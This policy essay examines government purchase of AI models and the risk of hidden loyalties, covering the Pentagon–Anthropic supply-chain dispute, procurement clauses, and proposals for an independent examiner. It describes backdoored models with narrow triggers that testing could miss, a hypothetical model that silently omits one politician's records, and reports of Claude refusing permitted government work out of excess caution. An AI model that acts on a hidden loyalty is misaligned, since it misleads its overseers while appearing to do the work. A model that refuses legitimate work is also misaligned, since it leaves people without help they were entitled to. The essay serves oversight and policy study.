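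ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't officially available in mainland China, partly because their American developers don't offer them there. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require public services to follow its content controls, and they let regulators have noncompliant foreign services blocked. That same year, regulators reportedly told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to give the public access to ChatGPT. These restrictions protect censorship as much as security. An American model that answers freely about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is working as its makers intended, but the Chinese authorities consider the answers themselves harmful.

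Each government distrusts the other's products because of who could give the developer orders, and neither could disprove the suspicion by testing.

### Choosing by use as well as by origin

A single country of origin is a crude label for a model, because the company's headquarters, the place where it trained the weights, the base model it started from and its owners' nationality can all point to different countries. A better test, based on Australia's 5G wording, is whether a foreign government can secretly direct the supplier. Officials could apply it separately to the developer of the weights, the company that hosts the model and whoever can send updates, since the answer may differ for each, even within a single product.

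A model's country of origin should count for more in some jobs than in others. If a foreign government can direct the host, that is reason enough to refuse a hosted service for any work with confidential files. When the weights run on an isolated machine, the remaining danger is planted behaviour, and the damage it could do depends on the task. A statistics office could reasonably use an isolated Chinese model to sort public survey comments into categories, because staff can check a sample and a slant would do little harm. The same office should be warier of letting the model write software for other departments. A defence ministry should not use it to rank targets at all. The DHS order makes no such distinctions, although an agency could raise them in a request for an exception.

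The US government has also started using a contract clause that doesn't depend on a list of names. The General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, the day DHS made the DeepSeek order public. It applies when an agency buys a language model that will handle government data. Contractors must notify the agency of incidents and changes to the model, and must disclose modifications made for a foreign government. They remain responsible even when another company controls the model, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains.

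The disclosure clause covers suppliers that no ban has named, such as an American company that builds on Qwen, but it depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. A contractor that rents its model from a developer may learn about a change only after the developer has made it. The clause also singles out foreign governments, so if the developer's own chief executive had planted a loyalty, the agency might receive only a routine notice that the model had changed.

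## Who should examine models built at home

The DeepSeek bans don't protect an agency if its American-made model secretly serves the developer's chief executive, or if a faction within the agency's own government has altered the model. The Pentagon did exclude an American developer, Anthropic, in 2026, but because the company openly refused to allow two uses of its model. Officials and judges then argued for months about backdoors, manipulation and trust, and often failed to distinguish an open refusal from a hidden loyalty.

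### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

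At first the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

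Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters reached the company on 4 March.

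### Whether Anthropic could alter a model in use

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

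Anthropic answered with evidence that the government didn't rebut. Once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The weights don't change on their own, so the model can't drift. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

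The government then backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, leaving distrust of the company as its main argument.

Anthropic's answer deals with remote control, but a loyalty planted before delivery wouldn't need later access. Lin criticised the government for not explaining why the Pentagon's own testing couldn't find hidden biases. That is a fair criticism of a four-page memo, but the experiments on narrow triggers suggest that such testing could easily miss a bias that depends on one. Michael was therefore right that a black box could contain a backdoor. The same is true of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which the Pentagon kept on GenAI.mil, so the concern was a reason to examine every vendor's model more closely, not to single out Anthropic.

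### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Section 4713, part of the 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
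| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Section 4713 lets a single agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases, so Hegseth didn't need the government-wide procedure that DHS later used against DeepSeek. When the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government had not issued a government-wide exclusion order against Anthropic.

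Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's own conduct weakened its case. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's cybersecurity model. MeriTalk reported that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

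In the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted the Pentagon's case. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), they reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain uses, and that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about changes after deployment. Unlike Lin, they found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

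Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's record describes different threats.

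The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander needs to know a tool will do a lawful job when asked. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. It is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker one for the supply-chain risk label, which also keeps contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work unrelated to surveillance or weapons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

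On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the majority had made a law meant for hostile foreign actors usable against any contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

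At the start of December 2026, no decision on that request had been reported, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling against the other designation also stood, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal. Congress may change the law first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that a defence bill would bar the Pentagon from applying the label to an American company for declining contract terms.

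### Telling an open refusal from a hidden loyalty

Anthropic's two limits were deliberate, and they arguably put the company's values ahead of the customer's interests. But they were in the contract, and the Pentagon had argued about them for months, so they don't meet the definition of a hidden loyalty, which must be undisclosed. Michael likewise cited Anthropic's terms of service when he called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

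For example, an analyst might ask a model to find suspicious patterns in a set of phone records. If the model declines and explains why, the analyst can use another tool and complain to the vendor. If it instead returns a report that looks complete but omits one politician's calls, the omission, unlike the refusal, could reflect a hidden loyalty, and the analyst has no reason to look further.

Some refusals fall between these cases. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Neither of Anthropic's two contractual limits obviously covers that work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. These refusals look like the result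 of safety training that was too cautious for the job. An agency can check by logging each refusal the contract doesn't explain and repeating the request with different names and countries. A model that refuses every version is probably badly tuned, but one that refuses only when a particular party would be embarrassed needs a proper examination.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could make such examinations harder. If a company states what its model won't do, the government can exclude it for manipulating its product. A company that trained its model to refuse the same things without saying so would keep its contract until somebody noticed. This gives companies a reason to hide such limits, though probably a modest one, because they would be in worse trouble if caught. It would make more sense for agencies to treat disclosed limits as contract terms and keep the supply-chain label for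 behaviour that a vendor hid.

### What federal buyers must ask vendors

The government's main rule on slant in the models it buys is an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order illustrates neutrality mainly by criticising diversity, equity and inclusion policies. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

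That exception makes the rule partly about disclosure, which brings it close to a ban on hidden political loyalties. But the rule's enforcement is much weaker than its wording suggests. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to get at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers from vendors. Agencies can ask for more, including training information, the results of bias tests and changes other companies made to the model. The order also tells the government to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

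A vendor could supply all of this for a model with a hidden loyalty. The people filling in the forms wouldn't know about a loyalty planted by a rogue engineer, and they would leave out one ordered by the chief executive. Bias tests might catch a model that praises one party in ordinary conversation, but the hypothetical procurement model that hides one supplier's late deliveries has no ideology to detect. The truthfulness principle would apply to the procurement model, but only after somebody had found the omission.

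The documents are still useful because an examiner can compare a vendor's account of its training with the model's behaviour. If the account is false, the government has grounds to end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But an administration that defines neutrality for itself may not notice a slant in its own favour. For example, an agency could buy a model that avoids every view the president dislikes and record it as unbiased.

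The General Services Administration (GSA) clause, under which vendors report incidents, changes and foreign modifications, has a similar weakness. An earlier draft, which GSA circulated in March at the height of the Anthropic dispute, would also have let agencies use a vendor's model for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on the vendor's own policies. That term would settle the argument over limits that vendors disclose in the government's favour, but it wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

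All these duties require a vendor to report to an agency. If a ministry's political leaders ask the vendor to fine-tune a version that plays down criticism of the minister, the vendor can satisfy the clause by reporting the change to that same ministry. Auditors elsewhere in government and members of the legislature would not be told.

### The examiner's conflict of interest

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this problem the basis of a proposal. The foundation, a Washington think tank, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so it had already opposed the Pentagon on a related question. Its argument has four steps:

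1. The same few models now help write what officials in every branch read, so even a small slant could affect many decisions.
2. CAISI, the NSA and the agencies' own testers have good reasons to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state.
3. These bodies all belong to the executive branch, so they have no such reason to look for loyalty to the president or to officials who work for him.
4. The executive has plenty of influence over developers. It awards their contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces competition law and decides which products agencies may buy.

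The foundation cites the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation as precedent for the last step. The Fifth Circuit found this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

The conflict matters even if nobody gives an order. In the newsletter version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman write that a company may bias its models on its own initiative if it thinks this will win faster approval or better contracts. The foundation adds that a government with access to check a model for hidden loyalties can use the same access to shape the model's behaviour.

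The Anthropic case supports part of this. Hegseth's threats show how much influence one department has over a developer. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation Hegseth approved cited an analysis from the department's chief information officer and attached a memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department conceded procedural errors in court. The person negotiating with a vendor shouldn't also write the assessment of whether it is a saboteur, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits.

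The Pentagon openly asked for fewer restrictions, and the case doesn't show that anyone asked for a hidden loyalty. The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin about whether retaliation took place, so the strongest evidence of abuse remains in dispute.

The foundation overstates some points. It describes the executive's evaluations as classified, but CAISI published its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi. It also treats the executive as a single actor with one set of interests, although a new president would have good reason to look for loyalties that the last one left behind. But that check comes late, and a loyalty meant to keep someone in power would be designed to stop a successor from taking office.

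### An examiner that answers to Congress

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or a new body with similar protection. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s until a new majority cut its funding in 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would check that they were loyal to the law above any official, and report its findings to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, independent researchers would test the commercial models.

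#### Secrecy

The most dangerous loyalties would be in models on classified networks. GAO already has staff with security clearances, so secrecy wouldn't entirely prevent it from examining these models, though intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Testing commercial models in the meantime would cover what congressional offices use, but not Claude Gov or similar versions. A clean result on one version is weak evidence about the other, because the two may behave differently. In the CDC incident, the commercial Claude refused work that a version adapted for government might have done.

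#### Skill

GAO's auditors mostly examine spending and programmes, and AI companies pay far more than Congress does. A small team could still do useful work on everyday slant. It could write matched files, such as a critical inspector general's report about the current president and an identical one about a predecessor, and ask a model to summarise each. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 400 answers for each person. For 20 politicians and ten kinds of task, that makes

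20 × 10 × 400 = 80,000 answers

A program could collect those answers in days, and staff could check a sample of the scores. Narrow loyalties are harder to detect. The foundation says outside testing would let a company truthfully tell a pushy official that inserting a backdoor "is not possible without detection", but the published audits don't support that claim. The company could honestly say that testing made detection more likely, which might still deter an official who would lose their career if caught.

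#### Access

Congress can pass a law requiring vendors to let the evaluator test their models, and could make this a condition of federal contracts. The evaluator would have a harder time getting the executive branch's own versions. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO had no standing. A president who had commissioned a slanted model could refuse to hand it over and expect any legal challenge to take a long time.

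The Supreme Court has also held, in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), that an official whom Congress can remove can't exercise executive power. That ruling concerned the head of GAO, so a GAO examiner could publish a finding but probably couldn't order an agency to stop using a model. Publication might be enough if the model has a crude slant that voters can understand, but a president could more easily ignore a subtle statistical finding.

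#### Political capture

Congress is partisan too, and if one party holds both the presidency and Congress, the majority may have little interest in funding tests that could embarrass its own president. The president also appoints the head of GAO, from names that a congressional commission recommends. The last head's 15-year term ended in December 2025, so the choice of successor could affect whether an examiner there is independent. A hostile majority can also remove an examiner's funding, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed.

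A congressional examiner might also overlook a model's loyalty to congressional leaders. That would be less worrying if CAISI kept testing too, because each body would have a motive to find what the other missed. Both could give an outsider a sealed copy of their test questions before testing, so that neither could quietly drop questions that gave awkward results.

The objections narrow the proposal but don't defeat it. A GAO unit could begin with two jobs that don't require solving the hardest detection problems. It could measure models' slant towards people in office, and it could keep copies of the hashes, training logs and test results for any model an agency fine-tunes for itself. If the agency later altered its records, they would no longer match the copies.

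### Comparing the examiners

The bodies below already examine models, or have promised to, apart from the proposed congressional examiner.

| Examiner | Independence | Access | Mandate to test for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Agreements with developers, and published weights | Covers backdoors and covert behaviour, with a focus on foreign models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the British government | Voluntary agreements with developers | Broad security research, with no specific duty to test for loyalty |
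| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them | Potentially the deepest, including training records | Depends on the terms the companies agree to |
| California's frontier AI law | State officials enforce it | Published safety plans and incident reports | None specific to loyalty |
| Proposed congressional examiner | Answers to Congress | Whatever the law grants | Explicit, including loyalty to the executive |

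CAISI is the obvious body to test models for loyalty to China or to a developer. But its published narrative test looked only for Chinese Communist Party positions, so it has not yet shown that it would test an American model for loyalty to American officials. Its director ultimately answers to a commerce secretary who used the DeepSeek results to promote American AI.

Staff at the UK institute helped run the largest published study of data poisoning, so the institute has relevant skills. It also has less reason than CAISI to protect an American president, and could ask American models about him with less worry about its budget. But it would still need the goodwill of developers, who can withdraw access, and British ministers may not want a quarrel with Washington. Britain would need someone else to check models for loyalty to the British government.

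In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators could be the best placed to catch a rogue employee, because they might read approval records and internal messages that no outside tester sees. They are in a weaker position against a chief executive who can end the arrangement. Britain partly dealt with a similar problem at the Huawei centre by putting a government-led board above it. The AI companies would need to promise to let evaluators publish their findings without permission and to publicly explain any dismissal.

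One advantage of state laws is that state officials don't work for the president. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Developers must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. California defines catastrophic risk as something that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition would leave out most slanted advice to officials.

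A state that wants audits to find hidden loyalties has to require auditors to look for them and specify which principals to test for, including its own governor, because auditors who are paid to check a list seldom look for anything else. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers pay for yearly independent audits of their compliance with the bill's safety duties. New York City already requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, which measure differences by sex, race and ethnicity because the law names those categories.

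None of these arrangements clearly covers the special versions that the military and intelligence agencies use. Vendors, cloud companies and the Pentagon test these versions before deployment, and the Pentagon decides whether to approve them. If Congress creates an examiner, the law should name these versions, because a general right to test "commercial models" would leave them out.
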